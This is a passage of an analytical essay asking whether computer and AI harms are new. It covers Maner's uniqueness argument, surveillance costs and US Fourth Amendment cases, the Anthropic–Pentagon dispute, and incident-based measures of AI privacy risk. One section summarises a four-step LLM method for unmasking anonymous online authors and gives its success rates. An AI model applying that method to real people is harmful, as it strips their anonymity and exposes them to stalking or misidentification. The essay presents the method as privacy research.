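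Maner compares this with a car's mechanical odometer, which also has a fixed number of digits and overflows, going back to zero after 99,999.9 kilometres. He rejects the analogy because the car keeps going, whereas a single corrupted word can bring down a whole computer. He says the comparison might be satisfactory if the engine, brakes and wheels all stopped working when the odometer rolled over, but no car does this.

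The car does not need to exist to do everything that Maner wants an analogy to do. Philosophers often rely on imaginary cases, and we see at once that a manufacturer who sold this car would have had a duty to fix the fault or warn drivers, because it could have worked out in advance when the brakes would fail. We can easily apply the same judgement to whoever wrote the hospital's calendar.

The hospital failure also has real analogies. In November 1965 a protective relay at a power station in Ontario tripped because it was set too low for the load the line had come to carry. The failure spread from line to line and cut off power to about 30 million people. As at the hospital, someone had set a numerical limit, ordinary use eventually reached it, and a tightly connected system failed. So the hospital case fails Maner's analogy test. It also fails his condition about unique properties, since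 odometers have fixed digits and power grids have parts that bring each other down. Maner can still say that this particular breakdown needed a computer, but that has no bearing on whether the moral problem is new.

#### Half a cent a month

In the other case, a bank's programmer writes code that moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own. He gains $6,000 a year, and each customer loses six cents. Maner finds three things unusual about the scheme. Moving the money costs far less than half a cent, the theft needs no attention once it is running, and nobody loses anything in which they have a significant interest. He concludes that we seem to have invented "a kind of stealing that requires no taking".

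But the programmer has taken $6,000 from other people. Moor discussed a very similar scheme in 1985, in which a programmer collected the fractions of a cent left over when a bank rounded off interest. He called it "an ordinary case of stealing". It interested him only because it depended on computers and because banks needed a policy for detecting it, since anyone who could not examine the program could easily miss the theft.

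A grocer with a crooked scale is a good analogy. He sets the scale once to read slightly heavy, and every customer then pays a little too much. He has to weigh the goods anyway, so cheating takes no extra work. No customer loses enough to care about, yet inspectors prosecute grocers for this, and few people think they are wrong to do so. A scale is a machine but not a computer, and the same intuition applies to the programmer, so the programmer's case also fails Maner's test. The programmer can rob far more people than the grocer can, but this amplifies an older harm rather than creating a new one.

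The case also shows that a wrong can do almost no harm to any one person. A regulator looking for injured customers would find 100,000 people with little to complain about. This is a problem for any law that relies on victims to come forward, as it was with grocers.

#### Perfect copies

Maner has better examples than these, such as the copying of software, where the owner keeps the file and the "thief" gets an identical one. An administrator at Brown University reportedly called software piracy "ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting or theft". Maner replies that it makes a moral difference whether the owner loses anything, which seems right. He rejects the analogy with photocopying because photocopies get worse with each generation.

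The quality of the copy matters less than he suggests. A printer who sets a pirated edition of a novel in fresh type can produce a book that reads as well as the original, and the author still has the manuscript. Britain passed a copyright statute in 1710 to deal with unauthorised printing. Authors and publishers had been complaining for centuries about people who took their work without depriving them of it. Unauthorised printing was a better comparison than the old case the administrator had picked.

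### New features and new problems

The best-known objection to Maner is that a unique technology does not necessarily raise unique ethical issues. McKinlay (2017), in *Introduction to Cyberethics*, a lecturer's summary of a textbook by the philosopher Herman Tavani, reports Tavani's view that it is a fallacy to infer one kind of uniqueness from the other. The abstract of *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* comes close to making this inference when it describes some issues as unique "because they inherit the unique properties of the technology".

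Maner argues that we have a duty to adapt computers for disabled users but no such duty with bicycles, because computers are more adaptable. Even if he is right, the unusual adaptability of computers only means that they fall under the old principle that we should remove barriers for disabled people when we can do so at reasonable cost. The same principle requires a ramp at a library.

Maner's argument about complexity is similar. A programmer would need about 10^66 test cases to try every possible input to a form that takes a 20-character name, a 20-character address and a ten-digit phone number. Maner concludes that software engineers have unique obligations to test their work thoroughly. But bridge builders also have to test their work as carefully as the danger requires. The duty is much harder to fulfil with software, and perhaps impossible to fulfil completely, which is a serious practical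 problem but does not make the duty new.

Maner does not rely on unusual features alone. The analogy test is meant to show that a new feature raises a new issue, because if the feature made no moral difference, we could find an old case that worked just as well. So the charge of fallacy is fair against the paper's abstract, but against the full argument it only shows how much depends on the test.

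What would the test prove if an issue passed it? Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, separates four claims that people may be making when they call computer ethics unique:

- **The meta-ethical thesis:** some acts involving computers do not fit the traditional categories of obligatory, permissible, good and supererogatory (good beyond the call of duty).
- **The normative thesis:** existing ethical theories cannot resolve some of the problems that computers present, even in the hands of a perfectly intelligent observer.
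- **The epistemological thesis:** some of these problems resist the analogies that usually help us see how ethical theories apply.
- **The property thesis:** computers have moral properties that no other non-living artefact has. Moral standing would be an example.

Himma quickly rejects the meta-ethical thesis, as there is little reason to think that we need a new moral category alongside existing ones such as "permissible". Maner's argument falls under the epistemological thesis, which is about the limits of our knowledge. Existing principles might cover a case even if we have no analogy to help us see how.

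Maner's last step goes from a lack of analogies to a need for new values and principles. It fails because that conclusion belongs to the normative thesis, which the epistemological thesis does not support. If we cannot see how a principle applies, we may need to think harder, collect more facts or wait for some court cases. Logical malleability and fixed word sizes are technical properties, so the property thesis would not follow even if only computers had them. That thesis was hard to take seriously for an office computer in the 1990s. Whether it is true of any AI system depends on questions about minds that were not part of this dispute.

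### The map of positions

Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, sorted the participants into five camps. Donn Parker represents the "no resolution" approach, which holds that computer ethics has no foundation. He asked people to vote on computing scenarios and found that they disagreed. Floridi and Sanders answer that disagreement about a question does not show that it has no answer. Donald Gotterbarn represents the professional approach, which treats computer ethics as a code of conduct for people who build computer systems. He liked to point out that the printing press and the aeroplane also transformed society, yet nobody teaches printing press ethics as a subject.

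They classify Maner as a radical and Johnson as a conservative. Against the radical approach, they argue that none of Maner's cases is uncontroversially unique, and that we should expect this because moral issues are too closely connected for any of them to belong to one field alone. They call it safe but uninteresting for a radical to reply that a unique issue will turn up eventually, because no evidence could refute that claim. They add that even a unique topic would not need a unique discipline. Doctors face moral problems that nobody else faces, but medical ethics still uses general ethical theories.

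Floridi and Sanders's main complaint about the conservative approach is that calling a problem a new species of an old one does not settle how different it is. A new species might be a trivial variation on its ancestors or so different that the old theories no longer help. This objection applies to Johnson. She says that we can draw on traditional principles while making allowances for new features, but she gives no way of telling when the allowances have become so large that we are really using a different principle. Floridi and Sanders also object that conservatives do not say which traditional theory to apply, and that they ask only what ethics can do for computing, ignoring what computing might contribute to ethics.

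They propose a theory called information ethics, which they call innovative. It treats everything that exists as an information object with some minimal claim to respect, and it counts damage to such objects as a kind of evil. They admit that the theory is not immediately useful for solving specific problems. It seems to be a step backwards for deciding whether a harm is new. Someone who has lost $6,000 or a medical record wants to know whether existing protections cover the loss, and extending moral concern to everything that exists does not help answer that.

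### What carries over to AI

The analogy test is still the natural way to argue about AI. One person describes a harm, another offers an older case, and they argue about whether it is close enough. One good analogy is enough to show that a problem is not unique, but even many failed searches can't prove that it is, because people may have looked in the wrong place.

Software had a partial precedent in the piano roll, although Johnson wrote that nothing with the characteristics of software had ever existed before. A piano roll is a series of instructions, coded as holes in paper, that a machine can carry out and a person cannot easily read. Publishers sold piano rolls, and composers wanted to be paid for them. The dispute over copyright in piano rolls raised one of the main questions about software half a century early, namely whether somebody can own a work that only a machine can read. Moor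 describes the dispute as part of the law's history but does not remark on this connection. The analogy does not cover everything that a program can do, because a piano roll can only play music.

Maner's list of unique properties needs checking before it is applied to AI. He limited his claims to serial computers of the standard design and noted that other designs, such as the highly parallel Connection Machine, might have different properties. Today's AI models run mostly on highly parallel chips, and developers train them on data instead of writing rules line by line. Some older observations apply even better now. In 1985, Moor worried about calculations too enormous for people to inspect. He also described SABRE, an airline booking system that sometimes recommended American Airlines flights when better ones were available, a bias its users could not see.

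Maner's rule that an analogy must involve a machine would do more damage now than in the 1990s. When a program books travel, negotiates prices or sends messages for someone, the obvious comparison is with an employee or an agent, and the law has dealt with both for a very long time. The comparison may be a bad one, since an employee can be sued and a program can't. But we would have to examine it to find out, and Maner's rule excludes it in advance.

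A failed search for an older parallel is better evidence that a harm is new if the people searching say beforehand which features of the case matter morally, and if they look beyond recent technology. For the woman who speaks through a synthetic copy of her own voice and has it stolen, recordings and telephones offer nothing very close. A closer parallel is the personal seal, which people in the Middle Ages used to authenticate documents. A thief with someone's seal could make promises and take on debts in the owner's name, and the owner would have to persuade everyone that the seal could no longer be trusted. That matches her loss of control over what others believe she has said, but not the rest of her loss, because the seal's owner could still explain what had happened in his own voice.

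## When more of the same becomes something different: surveillance

Maner's bank programmer only amplified an old harm, but making a harm larger can also change how it works. A threshold effect occurs when a small change in cost, speed or scale crosses a certain point and causes a large change in outcome. Surveillance is a good place to look for one because watching people used to be expensive, and we have estimates of what it cost.

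### A model of cost

Suppose someone is deciding whether to act against a target, for instance by trying to defraud or spy on them. It is worth doing if the success rate times the gain exceeds the cost:

*p* × *G* > *c*

Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a success gains 2,000, so that each target is worth 20 on average. An attempt is then worthwhile only if it costs less than 20. If the cost falls from 50 to 21, still nobody is targeted, but a further fall to 19 exposes the whole population. The number of victims would jump suddenly even though the technology had improved smoothly.

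In practice, some targets are worth more than others. Suppose a town of 1,000 has ten people worth 10,000 each and 990 worth 2,000 each, and 1% of attempts succeed. The average gain per attempt is then 100 for the ten and 20 for the rest, so the ten are already targets when an attempt costs 50, and the other 990 become targets once the cost drops below 20. The more widely the gains vary, the more gradually the number of targets rises as the cost falls. The success rate can change too. People who receive scam calls every day learn to hang up, which protects them somewhat from fraud, but people rarely know that someone is spying on them.

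The change described so far is only a sudden amplification. The harm changes in kind only if high coverage has an effect that low coverage does not. When the police can follow only a few people, everyone else can meet a journalist or a lover with good reason to think that nobody is keeping a record. When the police can follow anyone, even the people they never follow lose that assurance.

### Watching by hand

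The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, carried out manual surveillance on about as large a scale as anyone ever has. In 1989 it had roughly 91,000 full-time staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. Even so, it could closely follow very few people. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimate that following someone covertly on foot takes five agents at a time, and that an agent works 2,600 hours a year. Following one person day and night would therefore take about 17 agents. If all the Stasi's full-time staff had done nothing else, they could have followed about 5,400 people, or one East German in 3,000.

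Informers were cheaper, because they reported on people they already worked or drank with, but they also passed on gossip and saw only what their neighbours let them see. A tapped telephone call was useless until somebody listened to it. Officers kept their findings on paper. To find a file, they looked up a name on one set of cards to get a number, then looked up that number on another set. The files eventually filled more than 100 kilometres of shelves, far more than the staff could read or compare.

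The Stasi is also a problem for the threshold argument. East Germans did not know who the informers were, so many were careful about what they said to anyone. The state achieved much of the effect of total surveillance without having to monitor everyone. People therefore feared that anyone might be watching them, at any time, before there was technology that could monitor everyone constantly.

Bankston and Soltani worked out what it would cost US federal agents to track one person by different methods:

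| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The beeper saves money, but two agents still have to follow it by car. A GPS device needs agents only to install and remove it, so it costs about 1/300 as much as the beeper.

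They argue that the high cost of surveillance used to work as an unwritten right to privacy, an idea they take from the law professor Harry Surden. When a new technique removes that protection, they think the law should restore it. They suggest a rule of thumb for the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars unreasonable searches. Under this rule, using a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the previous one, or less. They admit that the figure of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

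One objection is that the rule punishes the police for being efficient, as the Supreme Court suggested in 1983 when it allowed beepers. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome efficiency but not radical increases in police power without new limits. A more awkward problem is that they compare each technique with the previous generation, so three successive techniques that each cut the cost to a fifth would make tracking 125 times cheaper without breaking the rule.

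Their figures also leave out the cost of reviewing the data. The Stasi struggled to review its tapes and files, and a GPS device does little to solve that problem.

### Judges on degree and kind

American judges have been arguing about differences of degree since before the web. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered whether journalists could obtain a man's criminal record from the FBI under the Freedom of Information Act. The entries came from public records, so an appeals court had thought he had little privacy left to protect. The Supreme Court disagreed because it saw a vast difference between papers scattered around courthouses and a computerised summary in one place. It held that the man had an interest in the "practical obscurity" of his past. No justice dissented, though two objected to a blanket rule for all such records.

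The cost argument appeared most clearly in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito thought this kind of surveillance had almost no eighteenth-century equivalent. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Five justices agreed that tracking someone for that long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they didn't say when the invasion began.

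In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court considered whether police could search an arrested person's phone without a warrant, as they could already search his pockets. The government said that the two searches were materially indistinguishable. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that this was like saying a ride on horseback is materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon. A phone holds years of photographs, messages and location records, which together reveal far more than anything people used to carry. All nine justices agreed that police generally need a warrant. But Justice Samuel Alito pointed out the odd result that police could still read a paper phone bill from one suspect's pocket without a warrant, but not the same list of calls on another suspect's phone.

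*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) divided the Court five to four. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records, 12,898 points in all, from his phone company without a warrant. Roberts compared this to fitting him with an ankle monitor. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, saw it as more of the same. Police had long been able to obtain bank statements and lists of dialled numbers from companies without a warrant, and he argued that these could be just as revealing as the location points, which were often accurate only to within many city blocks. Alito also dissented, despite his earlier argument about the tiny constable. He thought ordering a company to hand over its own records was different from searching the customer, however cheap it had become.

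Kennedy's comparison with bank statements is partly fair, but it misses that stored records let police trace a suspect's movements through weeks when nobody suspected him. No team of agents could do that, because agents can only follow someone after choosing to, so stored records pass the test for a new causal route. But the change came from phones and cheap storage, and did not require AI.

The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google which phones were near the scene. They obtained only a few hours of location data, compared with the days or months in *Carpenter* (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). A divided Court held that obtaining this data was also a search and generally requires a warrant (Bomboy, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under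 Fourth Amendment protection*, 2026). This makes the threshold harder to find. The length of the tracking mattered in *Jones*, but an officer could always have followed a man for a few hours. If a few hours of records are protected, the reason has to be something other than quantity, such as the ability of police to later look up everyone who was nearby.

These cases show that a legal rule can stop working when costs fall, which is the fifth sense of "new". They don't show that the people tracked suffered an injury nobody had suffered before.

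### When software does the reading

Governments were collecting huge amounts of data well before today's AI. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (ACLU and CDT, 2026), a court brief by two civil liberties groups, cites reports from 2013 and 2014 that the National Security Agency was gathering nearly five billion phone-location records and nearly 200 million text messages a day. US agencies also buy data that brokers collect from ordinary apps. One company that has supplied the military had code in a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from American phones, and its staff need only internal approval to search it.

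AI makes it easier to use data that has already been collected. A purchased file might contain the movements of thousands of phones without their owners' names. Software can infer an owner's name from where the phone is at night and during the workday, then add browsing records and social media posts. The ACLU and CDT say that work that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months now takes moments. They were writing in support of one side in a lawsuit and give no measurements, but AI has almost certainly made this work faster.

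Face recognition software turns each face in camera footage into a list of numbers and looks for close matches in a database, so nobody has to watch the footage. Local officials in much of the United States have adopted face-recognition cameras and number-plate readers, according to Bolts' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance* (2026). Courts have not settled whether this kind of analysis is a search under the Fourth Amendment, but *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that the reasoning in *Jones* and *Carpenter* suggests that it is.

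Low costs also change who can carry out surveillance. In 1980, an officer who wanted a former girlfriend followed needed several colleagues and an excuse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that officers around the country have been investigated and prosecuted for using location databases to stalk former partners and monitor rivals. In the model, satisfying one man's jealousy is too small a gain to have ever justified $275 an hour, but it can easily justify typing in a number plate.

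### Naming anonymous authors

The best measurements of what AI adds come from research on people who write online under false names. Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can identify someone. One study matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to named accounts on a film website. But these methods needed structured data, such as tables of ratings. Somebody had to read ordinary posts and follow up the clues, which was worth doing only for important targets.

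Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, could do this work. Their main method has four steps:

1. A model reads a person's posts and summarises the revealing details, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers and finds the most similar summaries among thousands of candidates.
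3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and either picks one or declines to guess.
4. A confidence score determines which guesses to keep.

The researchers needed to know the right answers to test the method, so they mostly used people who had never hidden their identities. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The method then had to find each person among about 89,000 accounts. When the confidence cutoff was set so that 99% of its guesses were right, it found 45.1% of the people. A version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

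The researchers also gave 338 stripped-down Hacker News profiles to an AI agent that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a more realistic test on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent correctly named 9 of 33 people, as far as the researchers could verify.

The method was much better at identifying people who had written more. One test split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match them. With 90% of its guesses correct, the method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The Hacker News results probably overstate the danger to careful people, because those users had linked to their LinkedIn pages and so were not trying very hard to hide.

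Mass searches also produce mistakes, and the number depends on how many accounts have a match. Suppose a method finds half of the people who have one, and wrongly names somebody for one in 200 of those who don't. If 100 out of 10,000 accounts have a match, it names 50 people correctly and about 50 wrongly. Lermen and colleagues could avoid such a high proportion of errors by accepting only the most confident guesses. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method could find about 9% of those people, with 90% of its guesses correct. But a police force that made 100,000 identifications at that rate would still name the wrong person 10,000 times.

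Lermen and colleagues write that the models work by reducing cost, and not necessarily by exceeding human ability, since a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. The harm therefore comes about in the same way as before, but at lower cost. If an investigator costs $50 an hour, Bankston and Soltani's figure for an FBI agent, and needs four hours per person, the total is $200, and the AI agent, at $4, is 50 times cheaper. That would easily pass Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test, though they proposed it only for tracking people's locations. The protection offered by a false name has changed more than the method of investigation. It used to cover almost everyone who was not worth a few hours of an investigator's time, and it now covers far fewer of them.

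### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, whether existing law can handle cheap surveillance became part of a dispute between the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

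Anthropic told the department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways existing law was not written to address. It also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Common Dreams quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying publicly that such surveillance posed "serious, novel risks". He conceded that some of it might be legal, but argued that the law had not kept up with software that can combine scattered location, browsing and social records, according to Free Press Journal's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*.

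The department's spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, existing rules cover the danger and a supplier should not add its own. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns understandable in a meeting, but later accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a conservative policy group, argues that the military cannot plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

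On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The district court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. In September a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation under another statute, finding that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). Neither ruling depended on whether AI surveillance is a new kind of harm. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and it was still pending in November.

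The spokesman's assurance depends on what counts as mass surveillance. The ACLU and CDT, which support Anthropic, argue that no federal statute stops agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. If they are right, an agency could use AI to search purchased records on millions of Americans and stay within the contract's "lawful uses". *Chatrie* was about data that police demanded from a company, so it does not clearly cover data that police buy.

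Hegseth has a better argument about who should decide. Even if the law is out of date, it does not follow that a company should fill the gap through its terms of service. Anthropic's restriction also does not fit well with the claim that the technology makes the harm new. Its policy for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, even though foreigners' scattered records have become just as easy to combine. The restriction depends on the much older question of whom a government may watch.

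### Who gets watched

Several scholars think that who holds power matters more than what surveillance costs, and that each new tool is used on the same groups as the last. In *Dark Matters* (2015), the sociologist Simone Browne traces modern surveillance to slavery. In eighteenth-century New York, the law required enslaved people to carry a light after dark unless a white person was with them. Oscar Gandy's *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) described how companies and governments used records to sort people by their presumed value. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) compared American welfare software with the poorhouse. One county scored families for the risk of child abuse using records from public services that better-off families seldom used. Some people conclude that police surveillance technology should be banned because it expresses a discriminatory power that cannot be reformed,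 one of the positions discussed in Ferguson's *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (2022).

Recent practice gives this view considerable support. A brief by the ACLU and CDT gives examples of US agencies using AI to find leads for immigration enforcement and to look for "alleged terrorist sympathies" in social media posts. But the same brief describes immigration officials profiling millions of residents from utility records, driving licences and number plates. The cost model predicts this mass profiling, because cheaper surveillance makes it worthwhile to record people who were never worth following.

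The two patterns are compatible if we separate recording people from acting against them. Storing one more person's movements costs almost nothing, so agencies record nearly everyone. Stopping a car, detaining someone or taking a family to court still requires officers and judges, so agencies have to choose whom to act against, and they may choose the same people as before. Browne and Eubanks would then be right about who suffers most, but people whom earlier systems did not cover would also lose their practical obscurity.

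Counts of searches and stops, broken down by group, would help show how far each reading is right. Suppose police in a city used to run 1,000 searches a year, 700 of them on people from poor districts where a fifth of the population lives. With AI they run 100,000. If 70,000 of those are on people from the same districts, the old pattern has grown. If 20,000 are, searches are now spread in proportion to population, and we would need to check whether stops and arrests are too. Agencies seldom publish such figures, and incident databases are a poor substitute because people who don't know they were searched can't report it.

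Cities also adopt cameras and plate readers at different times, which creates a natural experiment. Researchers could check whether people with no particular reason to fear the police stop attending protests or visiting certain clinics soon after their city installs the devices. If they do, surveillance is harming people whom nobody has singled out.

A rise in costs would be just as informative. After *Jones*, the FBI replaced many of its GPS trackers with teams of six to eight agents, according to a news report that Bankston and Soltani cite. If surveillance depends mainly on power, the FBI should have paid more and kept following most of the same people. If it depends mainly on cost, agents should have dropped most of them, starting with those who mattered least to an investigation. The FBI's records from 2012 could show which happened.

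## Measuring what AI adds: baselines, incident records and marginal risk

Bankston and Soltani could compare the cost of following a suspect before and after GPS, but hardly any other AI harm comes with such figures. To find out what AI has added, researchers usually either review incident reports and judge what part AI played in each, or run experiments in which some people get AI and others do not. Both methods need a baseline, and the answer often depends on which baseline the researchers choose.

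### Coding 321 privacy incidents

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest attempt so far to count how often AI creates a new risk. Its baseline is a list of privacy violations that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006, well before modern AI was common in products. Solove's four groups cover collecting information (such as surveillance), processing it (such as combining scattered facts about someone), spreading it (such as exposing a person's private life), and directly invading someone's space or decisions. He defined the violations without reference to technology, which makes the list useful for comparing different periods.

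The incidents came from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI controversies that journalism professionals maintain. In August 2023 it held 1,049 cases, of which 364 had a privacy tag. Lee and colleagues dropped tagged cases that did not involve AI or did not affect users' privacy, which left 310. They also checked a random tenth of the untagged cases and found 11 more. The final 321 date from 2012 to 2023.

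Two of the researchers then discussed every incident and judged what AI had done to each privacy risk in it. They used three labels:

- **Created:** the capabilities or requirements of AI were "fundamental enablers" of the risk, as with deepfake pornography.
- **Exacerbated:** AI was not the root cause, but it increased the scale, scope, frequency or intensity of the risk.
- **Unchanged:** AI made no meaningful difference. When hackers broke into a firm's security cameras, for example, the fault was ordinary bad security, although the cameras could recognise faces.

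AI had created or exacerbated a risk in 298 of the 321 incidents (92.8%). This figure is easy to misread because it combines risks that AI exacerbated, which the continuity thesis predicts, with risks that AI created, which the discontinuity thesis requires.

One incident can involve several risks, so the counts for each type of risk add up to 820 labels. AI created the risk in 251 of them (31%), exacerbated it in 436 (53%) and left it unchanged in 133 (16%).

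| Type of risk | Created | Exacerbated | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into someone's physical space | 0 | 154 | 6 |
| Surveillance | 0 | 134 | 16 |
| Exclusion (no notice or control over one's data) | 0 | 73 | 76 |
| Identification | 124 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggregation (inferring new facts from combined data) | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Secondary use of data | 0 | 33 | 6 |
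| Physiognomy (judging character from appearance) | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Increased accessibility of data | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Distortion (false portrayals) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Insecurity | 0 | 5 | 12 |

(Lee and colleagues give no split for physiognomy, distortion and increased accessibility, so these rows follow their general description of each type.)

The 92.8% is also high partly because an incident can have several risk labels. An incident counts as changed if AI altered any one of its risks, and the average incident has between two and three. When each label is counted separately, AI changed 84% of the risks.

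### How much depends on the coding rule

Under the coding rule, a risk that only grows in scale counts as exacerbated, not created. Lee and colleagues apply this rule to surveillance, where AI increased the amount of data collected and the number of places it came from. Yet they label all 124 identification risks as created, and for 117 of them, their reason is that AI identifies people at greater scale, faster or in more places. The other seven involve what looks like a new ability: recognising people from poor material, such as a partly covered face.

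Of the 49 aggregation cases, 39 have the same problem, since the stated reason is again scale, speed or ubiquity. Solove wrote in 2006 that combining data about people was becoming "much easier", so the baseline already describes this trend. If we move these 39 and the 117 identification cases to "exacerbated", as the rule seems to require, the number of created risks falls from 251 to 95, or 12% of all labels.

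One could reasonably defend the original labels, since a large enough change in scale can have effects of its own. A camera system that names every fan entering a stadium, for example, does something no number of guards could do. But the same argument applies equally to surveillance and intrusion. If those also count as created wherever AI increased their scale or ubiquity, the total rises to 539, or 66%. The figure for the same incidents is therefore 12% or 66%, depending on how we treat scale.

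Physiognomy, the practice of inferring someone's character from their face, body or voice, shows a different weakness. The 27 cases include software said to detect sexual orientation from photographs and a system that lenders used to judge honesty from the voice. Lee and colleagues call physiognomy an entirely new category because Solove's list does not contain it, though they also describe the practice as "resurging". People have practised it for centuries, and in the 1870s the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso claimed that he could recognise born criminals by their skulls and faces. Solove was cataloguing privacy problems for lawyers in 2006 and had little reason to include a discredited science, but a list from 1880 would have included it.

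Without physiognomy, 68 created risks remain, about 8% of the total. Most involve fake images and voices, uncensored pictures, or sensitive facts that software has inferred. Even for these risks, "created" means roughly that the harm comes about in a new way. Lee and colleagues compare distortion to slander and libel, which also damage a person's reputation.

Two coders independently sorted 65 of the incidents by type of risk. Their average score on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.94 out of 1. (If two people would agree half the time by guessing, a kappa of 0.94 means they actually agreed 97% of the time.) This score covers only the type of risk, such as whether an incident involved surveillance. The coders decided what AI had created or exacerbated by discussing the cases together, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed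 on that independently. Researchers could fairly easily repeat the exercise with coders who work separately and follow a fixed rule, using a second baseline as well as Solove's.

The study is still an advance, because most lists of AI risks do not compare them with anything. *Privacy in the Age of AI* (Billiris, Gill and Bandara, 2025) reviews 45 studies and describes AI's privacy challenges as "unprecedented", but the risk that appears most often in its results is human error, such as sending data to the wrong person. Its 19 risks also include badly configured systems and dishonest employees, which are risks for any office that keeps records. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. It codes whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether the risk is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release,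 but not whether it is new.

### Why incident counts mislead

The AI Incident Database, another public collection, held more than 3,000 instances in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm, according to Slattery and colleagues. Part of any rise in such a count comes from better detection, so the rise alone doesn't show how much harm AI adds. People who have heard of deepfakes, for example, are more likely to recognise and report one. If the FBI's new count of AI-related complaints goes up next year, some of the increase will come because victims and officers have got used to the category.

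Criminals also substitute new methods for old ones. If a gang that used to hire a mimic now clones voices with AI, each of its frauds counts as an AI incident, even if it defrauds as many people as before.

The databases also depend heavily on the press, and reporters look for what is unusual. A retired couple who lose $15,000 to a cloned voice may make the national news, but they probably wouldn't if they had lost it to an ordinary caller. The databases therefore tend to contain too many unusual cases, which makes AI harms look newer than they are. They also miss harms with no obvious victim, such as a secret score that keeps someone from getting a flat.

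Lee and colleagues drew their 321 privacy incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and checked in two ways how much it had missed. The repository contained 13 of 15 privacy incidents they gathered from social media and published research. They also took a random sample of 50 privacy entries from the AI Incident Database, of which 30 were relevant, and found only 17 of those in the repository. If the two databases had collected incidents independently, this 17-of-30 overlap would imply a total of about 570 incidents. The real number is probably higher, because an incident that no journalist noticed is likely to be missing from both.

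### Separating the causes of a rise

The reported and real effects of AI can differ widely. Suppose reports of a certain fraud rise from 100 to 300 in the year after a new AI tool comes out.

1. Victims have become more willing to come forward, and the share of cases that they report has doubled from 10% to 20%. The true number of cases has therefore risen from 1,000 to 1,500.
2. Of those 1,500 cases, 900 involve AI.
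3. Of those 900, 600 would have happened anyway, because the same criminals would have used older methods.
4. AI has therefore added 300 cases.

Without AI there would have been 1,200 cases, so 200 of the 500 extra cases had some other cause, such as a recession. A newspaper could use the figures to report that the fraud had tripled or that AI was behind 60% of it, but AI raised the number of victims by a quarter.

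The third step is the hardest, because nobody can observe what the criminals would have done without AI. If 800 of the cases would have happened anyway, AI added only 100. If only 300 would have, AI added 600, which is more than the whole rise, so the fraud would have become less common without AI.

Uneven reporting adds further distortion. Suppose victims report 25% of the AI cases and 12.5% of the others. There are still 300 reports, but 225 of them, or 75%, now involve AI, although AI's true share of cases is 60%.

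Counting cases also ignores how bad they are. If the average loss in the 600 substituted cases rose from $2,000 to $3,000 because the cloned voice was more convincing, AI added $600,000 to those victims' losses. The 300 extra cases, at $3,000 each, add another $900,000. Counting only the extra cases would miss two-fifths of the losses AI added.

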